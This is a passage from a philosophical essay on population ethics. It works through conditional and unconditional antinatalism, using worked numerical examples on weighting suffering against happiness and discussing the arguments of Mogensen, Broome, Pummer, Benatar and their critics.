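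If that is right, a few miserable lives among billions of good ones do not show that the births make the world worse overall. Mogensen also uses a version of this argument to criticize Benatar, replacing good and bad lives with good and bad periods in one woman's life.

The weak point is the claim that C is better than B. It is plausible if happiness and suffering trade one for one, but a conditional antinatalist will not grant that. If each unit of welfare below zero counts as much as *w* units above it, B is worth 7 and C is worth 10 − *w*, so C is better only if *w* is less than 3. Mogensen could raise the third person's welfare from 5 to 50, and the argument would then work for any weight below 48. But no such increase will persuade someone who thinks that the second person's suffering has passed a lexical threshold, or who refuses on principle to push one person's life below zero for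 another's benefit.

The same point limits the reply when it is applied to real births. The reply works only if the new people's actual lives, good and bad together, are better than an alternative in which every one of them has a life at least barely worth living. The 1,000 births easily meet this condition, since on most views 990 excellent lives and 10 bad ones are better than 1,000 lives barely worth living. But if suffering weighs heavily enough, or if enough of the lives are bad, the actual lives are not better than any such alternative, and the reply fails. So whether the neutral view avoids antinatalism depends partly on how people's lives actually go.

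Sixteen years before Mogensen used the idea, Broome noticed that neutral additions can cancel bad things. He called this kind of neutrality greedy, since it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them", and he thought this greediness discredited the neutral view. Neutral additions can cancel harms to existing people as well as the badness of miserable lives. Rabinowicz gives an example that starts with two people at welfare levels 30 and 40. Adding 100 people at level 1 is a neutral change. Redistributing welfare so that all 102 people are at 3 then raises the total from 170 to 306 and makes everyone equal, so it may well be an improvement, though he admits that this is less obvious than in smaller cases. If it is, the final world is not worse than the first, even though the two original people have each lost at least nine-tenths of their welfare.

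Broome's own example was global warming. In 2005 he expected it to cause hundreds of thousands of extra deaths a year, with no foreseeable end. It will also change how many people ever live, because the dead would have had descendants and because migrants will have children they would not otherwise have had. If those changes are greedily neutral, they may well cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad. A tax reform would be neither good nor bad for the same reason, since taxes affect how many children people have. Broome found this absurd and concluded that there can be at most one neutral level of welfare, so adding a person is nearly always better or worse than not adding her.

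This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Mogensen's reply. The feature of good lives that stops one miserable life from counting decisively against a generation of births also stops a great many deaths from counting decisively against a climate policy, and there is no obvious way to accept the first result without the second.

Rabinowicz thinks this consequence is tolerable, and that Broome has confused two meanings of "neutral". If adding a person left the value of the world unchanged, it should not cancel any good or bad. But adding a person within the neutral range makes the new world incommensurate with the old one, and we have no reason to expect that such a change won't cancel goods or bads. Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's theory gives little more guidance. Broome believes there is a single neutral level but that its location is indeterminate. In the example with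 102 people, subtracting a neutral level of 1 from everyone's welfare makes the crowded world better, by 204 to 68. Subtracting 3 makes it worse, by 0 to 64. If the level could be either, we cannot say which world is better.

Broome had also objected that incommensurateness looks contrived here, since adding one more happy person involves nothing like the clash between a mother and a country. Rabinowicz answers with an account of value on which one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it. Sometimes we may prefer either of two things, and he thinks this is true of adding a good life and not adding it. This fits Parfit's couple well, but it is harder to accept when it lets us prefer a world in which the planet has heated and millions have died.

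Thornley raises a different difficulty, about lives that contain nothing good or bad. Suppose the neutral range runs from 0 to 4, and a policy gives existing people 10 more units of welfare but also adds three people who spend their entire lives in a coma. Measured against a critical level of 0, the policy does 10 units of good. Measured against 4, each coma life counts as −4, so the total is 10 − 12 = −2. The policy counts as an improvement only if it does good at every level in the range, so adding the three blank lives prevents it from being one, despite the benefit to existing people. Thornley prefers to place the imprecision within lives, in the rates at which good things make up for bad ones. There may be no exact truth about how much pleasure makes a given pain worth having, and so none about whether some lives are good. He argues that this avoids the worst cases of greediness while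 keeping much of what attracts people to a neutral range.

### Reasons that permit

Broome allowed that the intuition might survive as a claim about what couples are responsible for, though he thought it failed as a claim about value. Pummer builds a theory of this kind, which is about which acts are wrong and does not rank outcomes. It depends on a distinction between requiring reasons, which can make it wrong not to do something, and permitting reasons, which can make an act permissible but never obligatory. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a stranger, and you can save him only by putting your legs in its path and losing them. His life gives you a requiring reason to help. Your legs give you a permitting reason not to, strong enough that you may refuse, though you may also make the sacrifice.

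He applies the distinction to creating people. The suffering a life would contain gives us a requiring reason not to create it. The happiness it would contain gives us no requiring reason to create it, but it does give us a permitting reason. We may therefore create Eve and need not, and we must not create Zeke. His third case is Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. If suffering counted against creating her and happiness did nothing at all, creating her would be wrong, and so would creating practically anyone. The charge against the neutral view would then apply within a single life. Pummer's answer is that Amy's 60 happy years provide a strong enough permitting reason to defeat the objection from her six bad months. He says the same of a version in which Amy has a 99 per cent chance of 60 happy years and a 1 per cent chance of nothing but six months of suffering.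 (Whether we may take such a chance with someone who cannot consent to it is a further question.)

The permission is weaker when the happiness and the suffering fall in different lives. Many people would think it wrong to create Albert, who would have 60 happy years, if this also meant creating Zara, whose whole life would be six months of suffering. Pummer thinks enough very happy people can change the verdict, and that it would be permissible to create billions of them along with one person whose life is only slightly miserable. He suspects, more hesitantly, that the same is true if that person is Zeke. He does not think any number of barely happy people could justify creating Zeke, so he avoids the totalist's problem with the Very Repugnant Conclusion without using a lexical threshold.

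The theory also handles some choices between possible children. If we could create either Amy, with her six months of suffering, or Bobby, with the same happiness and no suffering, it would be wrong to create Amy, because she would have no extra happiness to justify the extra pain. If neither child would suffer, and Amy would have 40 happy years and Bobby 60, Pummer accepts that we may create either. Many people will find this hard to accept. He replies that a life without even boredom or a frustrated wish is very hard to imagine, and that the intuition against creating Amy weakens when we try.

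In a harder case for Pummer, pressing a button will save Fred from a broken toe and, as a side effect, bring Amy into existence. Pummer thinks you must press it. But Amy's life would include six months of suffering, which is worse than a broken toe, so the requiring reasons seem to favour not pressing. Amy's happiness can't change this, because it only permits. Pummer therefore adds that when happiness justifies the suffering in a life in the right way, it also silences that suffering, so that the suffering no longer competes with other people's claims. This gives the verdict he wants, but it also means that happiness does more than permit, since it can determine whether you may leave Fred alone or must help him.

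The most important question Pummer leaves open is how much happiness is enough. Amy has 120 months of happiness for every month of suffering, and few people would object to creating her. Pummer tells readers who do object to imagine more happiness or less suffering, and warns that the higher the ratio they require, the closer they come to antinatalism. Someone who required ten times as much happiness as suffering would accept creating Amy, but would object to creating a woman who spent one year in eight in misery and enjoyed the other seven, and there may be many lives like hers.

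## Conditional antinatalism: from a heavy weight on suffering to a verdict on births

Anyone who requires a certain ratio of happiness to suffering before creating a life can write the requirement as a sum. Let H be the happiness that prospective parents should expect the child's life to contain, and S the suffering. Let w be the weight on suffering, the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Let E be the child's effects on everyone else, including the parents, with suffering weighted in the same way. Then:

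value of a birth = H − wS + E

When w is 1, this is the totalist's sum. Conditional antinatalists who argue from suffering set w above 1 and add the factual premise that the sum is negative for many or most actual births. They also have to assume that it is wrong to bring about the worse outcome. Someone could reject this assumption by saying that parents may give their own interests more weight than a stranger's, although E gives those interests no extra weight.

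### A hundred births

Suppose 100 couples have one child each, and ignore the effects on other people for now. Ninety of the children have good lives, each with 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The other ten have bad lives, each with 20 units of happiness and 80 of suffering, perhaps because of a painful illness that begins in childhood. Nobody can tell in advance which children will be which. These figures are invented, and people disagree about the real ones, but they show how the argument works:

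happiness: (90 × 60) + (10 × 20) = 5,600

suffering: (90 × 10) + (10 × 80) = 1,700

If happiness and suffering count equally, the births are worth 3,900, or 39 per child, and a totalist would welcome them. If suffering counts double, they are still worth 2,200. The total reaches zero when w, the weight on suffering, is 5,600 ÷ 1,700, or about 3.3. At a weight of 4, the births are worth minus 1,200, so it would have been better if none of the couples had had a child.

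At that weight, each good life is still worth 60 − 40 = 20, which makes 1,800 for all ninety. But each bad life is worth 20 − 320 = −300, and the ten together come to −3,000. An antinatalist who sets w at 4 therefore objects to births only because each couple runs a one in ten chance of having a child with a bad life. If a test before conception could identify the ten couples whose children would have bad lives, this antinatalist would be happy for the other ninety to have children. At a weight above 6, no test would help, because even a good life, with its 10 units of suffering, would be worth less than zero.

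### The Happy Child and the Wretched Child

Parfit's puzzle about the Happy Child and the Wretched Child gives one argument for setting w above 1. In the version in Rozas (2021), *Two Asymmetries in Population and General Normative Ethics*, the Happy Child's parents would be slightly worse off for having him, and the Wretched Child's parents would be happier for having her.

We can give these children the two kinds of life from the hundred births and invent figures for their parents. If the Happy Child causes his parents 5 units of suffering, the total at a weight of 1 is 60 − 10 − 5 = 45. A totalist concludes that having him would be better, and perhaps that his parents should have him, which many people find hard to believe. If the Wretched Child gives her parents 40 units of happiness, the total is 20 − 80 + 40 = −20, and the totalist agrees with everyone else that they should not have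 her. Rozas then changes the case so that the parents gain more than the child loses. If they gain 70, the total is 10, and the totalist has to say that having her makes the world better.

Philosophers usually treat these cases as a conflict between two approaches. What Rozas calls narrow person-affecting views give special consideration to particular people's gains and losses, which philosophers usually take to favour the parents, who exist whatever happens. That excuses the first couple, but it seems to let the second couple have the Wretched Child. On impersonal views, everyone's welfare counts equally, including that of people who might never exist, so having the Wretched Child becomes permissible if her parents gain enough. Rozas argues that both approaches fail because they leave out the possibility that suffering counts for more than happiness. With w at 2, the Wretched Child's birth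 is worth 20 − 160 + 70 = −70, despite her parents' large gain.

Giving suffering extra weight works better for the Wretched Child than for the Happy Child. In the second version, any weight above 1.1 makes the Wretched Child's birth bad. The Happy Child's birth is good if w is below 4 and bad if it is above 4. Most people think the couple may choose whether to have him, but the weighting gives that result only if w happens to be exactly 4. Rozas recognises that views which give suffering priority differ here. On some of them, nobody ever has a reason to create the Happy Child. Others allow it if it causes no suffering at all, a condition Rozas considers unrealistic.

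No finite weight makes the Wretched Child's birth bad in every case either. At a weight of 4, her birth still counts as good if other people gain more than 300 units of happiness from it, which could happen if it pleased enough of them. The two cases suggest that misery and happiness count differently, but they are poor evidence for any particular value of w. Pummer's distinction between requiring and permitting reasons explains much of this pattern without giving a unit of suffering any extra weight.

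### Where the weight falls

So far the weight has applied to every unit of suffering, including suffering in lives that are good overall. We could instead add up each life one for one and apply the weight only to lives that are below zero. A good life is then worth 60 − 10 = 50, and a bad one 20 − 80 = minus 60:

good lives: 90 × 50 = 4,500

bad lives: 10 × 60 = 600

The births are now bad on balance only if w is more than 7.5. Someone who sets w at 5 would oppose them if the weight applies to each unit of suffering, but welcome them if it applies only to whole lives.

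The two methods rest on different moral ideas. Someone who weights each unit thinks suffering is worse than happiness is good, so a person's happiness can't easily make up for her own suffering. Someone who weights whole lives thinks a person's happiness can fully make up for her own suffering, but other people's happiness can't so easily make up for a life that goes badly overall.

Suppose a woman with one of the good lives looks back at age 80 and says she would gladly live it again. At a weight of 7 on each unit of suffering, her life is worth 60 − 70 = −10, so an antinatalist has to tell her it was not worth starting. That is awkward, because she knows what her suffering was like and thinks it was worth it. If the weight applies only to whole lives, her life is worth 50, however heavy the weight is.

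Weighting whole lives also has an awkward result. If Parfit's life of ecstasies and agonies holds 1,000 units of agony and 1,001 of joy, it counts as slightly good however large the weight. Ajantaival (2024) calls such lives rollercoasters, and objects to any theory on which enough happy moments can offset any amount of unbearable agony. People who share that reaction but also sympathise with the woman of 80 may want the weight to depend on how intense the suffering is, so that her disappointments and bad back get ordinary weight and agony gets much more.

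One can also apply a weight at both stages, and then neither has to be large. If each unit of suffering counts double, a good life is worth 40 and a bad one minus 140, so the good lives total 3,600 and the bad ones minus 1,400. The births are then bad on balance if bad lives also count about 2.6 times as much as good ones. Many people who would reject a weight of 7.5 might accept both of these smaller weights.

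### The ratio required and the ratio expected

The hundred births contain about 3.3 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, so anyone who requires a higher ratio should judge them bad on balance. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus compares the ratio of good to bad that a person requires with the ratio she expects the future to contain. If she requires 100 to 1 and expects 1,000 to 1, she should think the future is worth having, and will tend to favour work on preventing human extinction. If she requires more than she expects, she will tend to prefer work on preventing vast amounts of suffering.

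Applying the comparison to births separates moral disagreement from factual disagreement. A woman who requires a ratio of happiness to suffering of 2 and expects 3.3 will favour the hundred births. Her brother expects the same ratio but requires 5, so he will oppose them. Their cousin also requires only 2, but he opposes the births because he thinks people hide most of their misery and the true ratio is nearer 1. A philosophical argument might change the brother's mind, while a good survey might change the cousin's. Someone who is pessimistic about the facts can therefore be a conditional antinatalist while giving suffering only a very modest weight.

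To find the ratio a person requires, Althaus suggests asking her how many people would have to live in a utopia, free of involuntary suffering, for her to create a world in which 100 others suffer extremely. Because the suffering and the happiness fall in different lives, her answer reflects the weight she puts on whole lives more than the weight she puts on each unit within a life. The hundred births produce nine good lives for every bad one, so someone who would require 20 good lives to make up for one bad life should oppose them. She can work this out without measuring anyone's happiness in units.

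Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, put a similar question to 172 people in a pilot study. For a world in which 10 people generally suffer, the median answer was that 1,000 generally happy people would be needed, or 100 for each person who suffers. These answers were more lopsided than in the main study. Taken literally, they imply that the typical respondent would oppose the hundred births, and probably most real ones. More likely, people hadn't thought about births at all, or the word "suffer" made them picture something much worse than an unhappy life.

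Althaus is cautious about these numbers. He doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a claim that one matters ten times as much as the other is imprecise until we specify which happiness and which suffering. His example is Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. The first answer makes her look like an antinatalist and the second like a totalist. He also expects answers to drift over weeks or years and to change with the wording, such as whether a question asks about preserving a world or creating one. The expected ratio has the same problem. Someone who counts friendship and knowledge as goods will expect a higher ratio than someone who counts only pleasure, even if they predict the same lives.

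Anyone comparing the two ratios therefore has to measure them in the same way. If she sets w at 10 while thinking of torture, but counts every boring afternoon as suffering when she estimates S, she will oppose almost every birth because she has changed the meaning of "suffering".

### Adding everyone else

Effects on other people can reverse the verdict in either direction. At a weight of 4, the average child among the hundred has 56 units of happiness and 17 of suffering, so her life is worth 56 − 68 = −12. Her birth is justified only if E is more than 12. If she affects only other people's suffering, she must reduce it by more than 3 units. If she affects only their happiness, she must increase it by more than 12 units. Her parents alone might gain that much, but this is not obvious, since they would also lose sleep and money and worry about her for decades.

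The amount of suffering a child must spare others to be worth having rises with the weight w placed on suffering, toward a limit of 17 units, which is what she is expected to suffer herself. It is 17 − 56/w units, or 11.4 at a weight of 10 and 16.4 at a weight of 100. Under strict negative utilitarianism, which gives happiness no weight, she must spare others more than 17 units. So however heavily an antinatalist weighs suffering, a child who would spare others 18 units is still worth having, unless the antinatalist also accepts a lexical threshold or a rule against using one person's suffering to prevent another's.

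Ajantaival defends views on which nothing offsets suffering, and argues that on these views a life can still be worth living because of its good effects on others. A hospice nurse's life is worthwhile if she spares her patients more pain than she suffers herself. Her happiness has no value of its own, but it matters if it makes her a better nurse. Simon Knutsson, who also gives priority to suffering, goes further than giving it extra weight. He thinks it is always wrong to try to increase happiness, including by enabling more people to exist, when doing so means more suffering. Parents who accepted this could not justify having a child by appealing to their own joy or the child's, although they might still appeal to suffering that the child would prevent.

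So even the goal of minimising suffering doesn't lead directly to opposing births. Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, complains that antinatalists count the harms a new person causes but overlook the harms she prevents. He notes that Benatar mentions the animals who suffer when people destroy their habitat, but not the animals who are never born as a result, whose lives might have been full of suffering. Contestabile (2005), in *Antinatalism and the Minimization of Suffering*, accepts that in theory a growing population could reduce suffering and a shrinking one could increase it. But he expects the present growth of the world population to do more harm than good, and so thinks that people who give priority to suffering have good reasons to promote antinatalism. Vinding and Contestabile have similar values but disagree about E, and a few facts about animals and population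 growth could settle much of the disagreement.

The choice of where to apply the weight also affects E. If it applies only to lives that are below zero, relieving a contented neighbour's arthritis gets no extra weight, while relieving someone whose whole life is miserable counts w times as much. With w at 10, the hundred births are worth 4,500 − 6,000 = −1,500, or −15 per child. To outweigh this, each child would have to bring more than 15 units of benefit to people whose lives are going well, but only more than 1.5 units to people whose lives are below zero and will stay there.

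### One life that settles the matter

A lexical threshold can make all this arithmetic unnecessary. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) defines it as a level of lifetime welfare so terrible that adding even one life at that level makes a population worse, no matter how many good lives come with it. If any of the ten bad lives is that terrible, the hundred births make the world worse, however happy or numerous the other children are. Only effects of the same kind could justify the births, for example if the children grew up to prevent more lives as terrible as those ten.

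Mogensen does not say that we should accept this view. He points out that the threshold might be so low that we could reasonably doubt whether anyone will ever live such a life. He adds that we may have strong reasons to continue the human race that are unrelated to how the view ranks populations. So a couple who believed in the threshold would still have to decide whether to act on it.

They would also need to know what to do about risk. Hardly any couple expects to have a child whose life is torture, but no couple can rule it out. If any chance of crossing the threshold makes a birth wrong, every birth is wrong in practice. If some chances are small enough to ignore, the believer in a threshold has to say how small, and will end up making a judgement much like other antinatalists' choice of w. Some philosophers object to running such a risk with somebody else's life at all, regardless of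 the totals or the weight given to suffering.

### From "often" to "nearly always"

The sum can therefore turn positive in two ways. The child's own life can go better, through more happiness, less suffering or a smaller chance of a bad life. Or the child can do other people more good and less harm. A conditional antinatalist changes his verdict if either improves enough, but how far each can raise the sum depends on the weight given to suffering. In the table, the weight applies to each unit of suffering. The third column ignores effects on others, and the last assumes a one in ten chance of a bad life.

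| Weight on suffering | Value of a good life (60 happiness, 10 suffering) | Highest chance of a bad life at which a birth is not bad | Suffering the average child must spare others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45% | none |
| 2 | 40 | 22% | none |
| 4 | 20 | 6% | 3 units |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 7.7 units |
| 10 | −40 | no chance is low enough | 11.4 units |
| Only suffering counts | −10 | no chance is low enough | 17 units |

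At a weight of 2 on suffering, only couples whose child has more than about a one in five chance of a bad life should refrain from having children, and most people would already advise many of them against it. At 4, the antinatalist thinks creating lives is often wrong. She opposes the average birth but still approves of couples who have good reason to put the risk below 6 per cent. At 6 and above, no child with a life like these is worth creating for her own sake, and only her effects on others can justify the birth. Having children is then nearly always wrong in practice, unless new people usually do others a great deal of good.

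The view remains conditional even at a weight of 10. If medicine reduced the suffering in a good life from 10 units to 2, that life would be worth 60 − 20 = 40, and births could be good again. Only strict negative utilitarianism implies that the child's own life could never be a reason to have her, because even the best possible life, with no suffering, would then be worth exactly zero.

Someone who applies the weight only to whole lives is strict in a different way. She never objects to the good lives, because they are worth 50 whatever the weight. But the highest chance of a bad life she accepts falls from 17 per cent at a weight of 4 to 4 per cent at a weight of 20, and to just under 1 per cent at a weight of 100. She could think nearly every birth wrong in practice while believing that nearly everybody has an excellent life. Only better protection against the worst lives would satisfy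 her, and a large increase in ordinary people's happiness would make little difference.

### "Selective pronatalism"

With a weight of 4 on suffering, the conditional antinatalist approves of a couple having a child if the child has a 5 per cent chance of a bad life and disapproves if the chance is 8 per cent. In *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher*, Häyry (2024) dislikes that the view allows some people to have children and not others. He thinks people who want fewer births, rather than none, should be called selective pronatalists.

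Häyry and Sukenick illustrate their worry about the selection with three examples. The first is population control for the sake of the environment, which they object has in practice meant encouraging births in rich countries and discouraging them in poor ones. The second is the proposal that parents should choose the child with the best genetic prospects, which they call ableist. The third is John Stuart Mill's remark of 1859 that it is a "moral crime" to have a child without a fair prospect of being able to feed and educate it. They think Mill's principle, though more a caution than a prohibition, leads towards a policy on which the poor have no children and the comfortable keep having them. The selection would most affect people in poor countries, disabled people and people in insecure work.

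The complaint about the name is fair to some conditional antinatalists. Anyone who uses the sum H − wS thinks the world is better for containing a child whose sum is positive, which is what a pronatalist thinks about every good life. If suffering became rare enough, he would want as many births as a totalist does. But "pronatalist" doesn't fit someone who counts only suffering, or who combines a heavy weight on bad lives with the neutral view of good ones, since neither sees a child's happiness as a reason to have her. It would also be an odd name for someone who opposed 95 births in every hundred. Häyry and Sukenick claim no authority over the word "antinatalist", and the French dictionaries they quote define it as someone who aims to reduce the number of births, which would include someone who opposes most births.

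The complaint about injustice is more serious, and a conditional antinatalist has several answers to it. He can say that judging a birth wrong is different from setting a policy on who may reproduce. Forcing people not to have children would cause great suffering, which anyone who gives suffering great weight has to count. He can add that the sum doesn't always favour the rich, because E may be worse for a child who will grow up to consume a great deal. And where poverty makes bad lives likely, relieving it can meet the condition. Mill himself allowed that the state could provide for such children. This last answer is the most attractive, but it doesn't help a poor couple deciding now whether to have a child.

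None of these answers removes the selection entirely. Couples who carry a serious hereditary disease will still be told that they should not have a child. The conditional antinatalist can reply that nearly everyone already accepts this about Tay-Sachs disease, so his view differs from ordinary opinion only in where it draws the line. That is true, but where the line falls matters. The ordinary line covers only a few diseases that make a good life impossible, whereas a limit of 6 per cent could rule out parenthood for large numbers of people who are merely poor or unwell, and whose children would probably be glad to be alive.

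As suffering gets more weight, fewer couples pass the test and the view distinguishes less between couples, until at a weight of 6 nobody's child is worth having for her own sake. Häyry avoids selection by asking everyone to stop having children. So he has to defend eventual human extinction, which he accepts so long as it is voluntary.

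## Unconditional antinatalism, and where it parts from the conditional view

Someone who sets the weight on suffering at 10 would still welcome births if medicine made lives painless enough. Unconditional antinatalists would not, because they deny that a child's happiness counts in favour of creating her. Even if suffering disappeared altogether, they would at most be indifferent to births. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, restated the best-known argument for this position. Pain is bad and pleasure is good. When pain is absent, that is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it. When pleasure is absent, that is not bad unless somebody exists who misses it. These claims fill a table with four cells:

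| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar compares existing with never existing one row of the table at a time. In the row for pain, never existing is better. In the row for pleasure, existing has no advantage, because a child who is never conceived doesn't miss the pleasure she would have had. Never existing is therefore better in one respect and worse in none, so he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. He intends the right-hand entries as comparisons with the left-hand ones. Calling absent pain "good" means that it is better than the pain the person would have felt, and calling absent pleasure "not bad" means that it is no worse than the pleasure she would have felt.

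Benatar reaches this conclusion without giving suffering any extra weight. The philosopher David Boonin imagined a Lucky Child whose life holds 1 million units of pleasure and 100 of pain. Someone who weighs happiness against suffering would have to count suffering more than 10,000 times as heavily to object to creating this child. Benatar objects even when the two have equal weight, because on his view the million units of pleasure give existing no advantage over never existing. By the same reasoning, coming into existence harms a woman whose blissful life includes a single pinprick. The only exception is a life without pain, and he wrote in his 2006 book that we should be indifferent between such a life and none.

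Hallich (2022) defends the argument in *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry* but points out that accepting it doesn't settle whether coming into existence is a minor or a grave harm. If only the pinprick counts against the blissful life, the harm is presumably about as serious as a pinprick.

### Four everyday judgements

Hardly anyone disputes the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, Benatar treats absent pain and absent pleasure differently, and he defends this as the best explanation of four judgements that many people already make:

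- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones. This is the Procreation Asymmetry.
- It sounds strange to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not to refrain because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had her. A couple can't regret, for the sake of a happy child they never had, that they didn't.
- We are sad about people who suffer far away, but shed no tears for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

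Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, a review of the 2006 book, objected that if it is good for a child we never conceive that she doesn't suffer, because suffering would have been bad for her, then it should be bad for her that she has no pleasure, because pleasure would have been good for her. Harman also suspected that the argument equivocates. The world is plausibly better without the pain, but the argument requires the pain's absence to be better for the child, who in that case doesn't exist.

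In *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*, Bradley (2010) argued that Benatar's entry for absent pleasure was incoherent. Logicians have defined "good" as better than its absence, and also as better than something indifferent. On either definition, if pleasure is good and its absence isn't, then pleasure is better than its absence, and existing has an advantage. In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) reports Benatar's reply that a pleasure has to be better than its absence only when somebody exists who misses it. Bradley had already considered whether this difference could help. If absent pleasure has no value because it is not a state of any person, then absent pain has no value for the same reason, and never existing loses its advantage.

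Benatar says he judges both outcomes by the interests of the person who exists in one of them, and that by this standard the absence of her pain is surely better than its presence. But by the same standard her pleasure seems better than its absence, so he needs a further reason to treat pleasure differently. He offers one by accepting that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, but not that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. To discredit the second claim, he imagines "shmersons", beings who would greatly enjoy putting their fingers in their ears, and asks whether it is really worse that there are none. Few people will think so, but the example would be less persuasive if the pleasure were less silly, for instance if the missing beings were capable of friendship and music.

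He can also appeal to the four judgements, and he challenges his critics to explain all of them in some other way. Rivka Weinberg's explanation, much like the one about Eve's and Zeke's complaints, is that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. Benatar objects that she considers only cases where people break a duty not to create somebody miserable, or a supposed duty to create somebody happy. When people keep these duties, the happy person exists to benefit, but the miserable one doesn't exist to be any better off. He thinks Boonin's rival explanation leaves out the same cases. He adds that Boonin's rule about which acts are wrong can't explain regret or sadness, which don't depend on anyone having acted wrongly.

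He sees one way to fill the gap, which is to say that preventing harm takes priority over giving benefits when we create people. He thinks anyone who accepts this priority will end up an antinatalist anyway, because human lives contain so much harm. That may be true, but the resulting antinatalism would be conditional. A critic who accepted the priority but thought that ordinary lives contain little harm could consistently believe that having children is permissible.

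Harman's own explanation is similar. She thinks our reasons to avoid causing suffering are much stronger than our reasons to cause good experiences. Draper finds this incomplete because it doesn't explain why giving an existing person decades of extra happiness matters much more than creating someone who would enjoy decades of happiness. Benatar can explain this difference, because only the existing person would lose anything by dying.

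Even so, the four judgements are weaker evidence than Benatar supposes. Pronatalists already deny that a child's happiness gives no reason to have her. Another critic, David Spurrett, pointed out that people sometimes say they want a child for the child's sake. Benatar compares such talk to the way people address the dead in eulogies. Nobody is sad about the pleasure missing from the uninhabited island, which fits his view, but nobody is glad about the missing pain either, although he thinks its absence is good.

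### Jemima and Davina

Even if all four cells are right, Benatar must still show that "one disadvantage and no advantages" implies "worse overall". Critics have attacked this step with examples about hypothetical women.

Brown (2013), in *Reply to Benatar*, compares two painless lives that a woman called Jemima might have, one with more pleasure than the other. If we should be indifferent between a painless life and no life, then each of these lives seems exactly as good as never existing. They must then be equally good, although the one with more pleasure is plainly better for Jemima. In an earlier version of the example, one life contained neither pleasure nor pain, and Benatar had answered that never existing is better than that life, but his answer doesn't cover a mildly pleasant life.

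He might say instead that a painless life and no life are incommensurate, as defenders of the neutral view say about adding good lives. Mogensen's example shows why this wouldn't save his conclusion. Davina's life, if she has one, will last for two periods, and there are three possibilities for her:

never existing

(1, 1)

(5, −1)

The numbers are her welfare in each period, so (1, 1) is mildly pleasant throughout, while (5, −1) is blissful at first and then slightly painful. On Benatar's view, (5, −1) is worse for Davina than never existing, because it contains pain. But (5, −1) also seems better for her than (1, 1), since she gains 4 in the first period and loses only 2 in the second. Together, these rankings would imply that never existing is better than (1, 1). But Benatar accepts that a painless life, such as (1, 1), is no worse than never existing.

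So he has to give something up. He could say that (1, 1) is a harm after all, but nothing in his table counts against a life without pain. He could deny that (5, −1) is better than (1, 1), but giving suffering a heavy weight would not be enough, because the bliss could always be greater. He would have to hold that no amount of joy makes up for a slight pain, even for people who already exist, which would be hard to reconcile with his claim that missing pleasure is bad for them.

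Benatar could also say that pleasure counts when we compare two lives, but not when we compare a life with never existing. The three possibilities would then have no consistent ranking. Bradley thinks it safe to assume that Benatar wants a consistent ranking, since Benatar doesn't give one up to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

Mogensen thinks Benatar should stop inferring "worse overall" from "one disadvantage and no advantages". Davina's happiness could then cancel her slight pain without making it better for her to exist, which is greedy neutrality within a single life. Benatar could keep all four cells of his table, but not the conclusion that coming into existence is always a harm. People who dislike what greedy neutrality implies about climate policy may prefer another response, but each alternative requires Benatar to withdraw something he has said.

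Draper accepts the four claims but explains why Benatar's conclusion might not follow from them. Suppose Jane would have an exceptionally good life with some pain in it. Her pain would be bad whether or not she ever exists, but her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. By the standards that apply if she exists, her existing is much better than her never existing. By the standards that apply if she never exists, her pleasure counts for nothing, so never existing is better. Benatar's conclusion follows if we use only the standard that applies in both cases, which concerns pain. If we give both sets of standards equal authority, neither outcome is better.

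Draper prefers equal authority because it fits the common-sense judgement that somebody with a very good life would not have been better off never existing. This is unlikely to persuade Benatar, who regards people's intuitions on these questions as unreliable, according to the abstract on the University of Cape Town's *Better Never to Have Been* page. But he would still need a positive reason to use only the shared standard, and the four cells don't provide one.

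Draper adds that Benatar is asking what is better for Jane, not whether the world would be better with her in it. A totalist could agree that existing does not benefit Jane and still think her happiness improves the world.

### Desires and needs

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) reaches a similar conclusion without comparing pleasure with pain. He assumes that only the satisfaction and frustration of preferences matter, and argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Suppose a pill gives a man a strong wish for a certain lamppost in another town to be green, when it is already green. He has gained a satisfied desire, but it is hard to believe that his life has improved. If the lamppost were red, the same pill would harm him.

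A new child will have thousands of desires. If Fehige is right, the satisfied ones leave things no better than if she had never existed, and the frustrated ones make things worse. Even one frustrated desire would then make a life worse than none for the person who lives it, and since nobody gets everything she wants, this would be true of every actual life.

An antifrustrationist can answer both the Jemima and Davina cases. If the numbers measure satisfied and frustrated desires, then on this view Jemima's two painless lives are equally good, and (1, 1) is better for Davina than (5, −1) because it leaves none of her desires frustrated. But the same reasoning applies to people who already exist. It implies that a contented woman with few wishes has no reason, for her own sake, to take up the violin, and a good reason not to if she would sometimes long to play better than she can. Some Buddhists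 and Stoics might agree, but most people think learning to love something can make a life better even when it brings frustration.

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, treats the need to avoid suffering and the need to run one's own life as fundamental. Wanting a new smartphone every other year is not such a need. He calls his theory a strict negative utilitarianism, meaning that positive values have no moral weight, but unlike the usual version, it counts autonomy as well as suffering. On this view, a child's happiness can't justify creating her, while the pain and loss of autonomy she will experience count against it.

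When meeting one person's fundamental needs would frustrate another's, Häyry defers the verdict to a fuller assessment that includes common sense and proportionality, whereas simple minimisers of suffering would add up the frustration on each side. Having children is such a case, because couples who want a child have a need to run their own lives. He thinks their claim is weak, since a right to reproduce would imply that somebody who doesn't yet exist has a duty to be born, which he finds close to bizarre. He concludes that people have a strong prima facie duty not to have children, meaning one that further scrutiny could reverse.

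### A world with very little suffering

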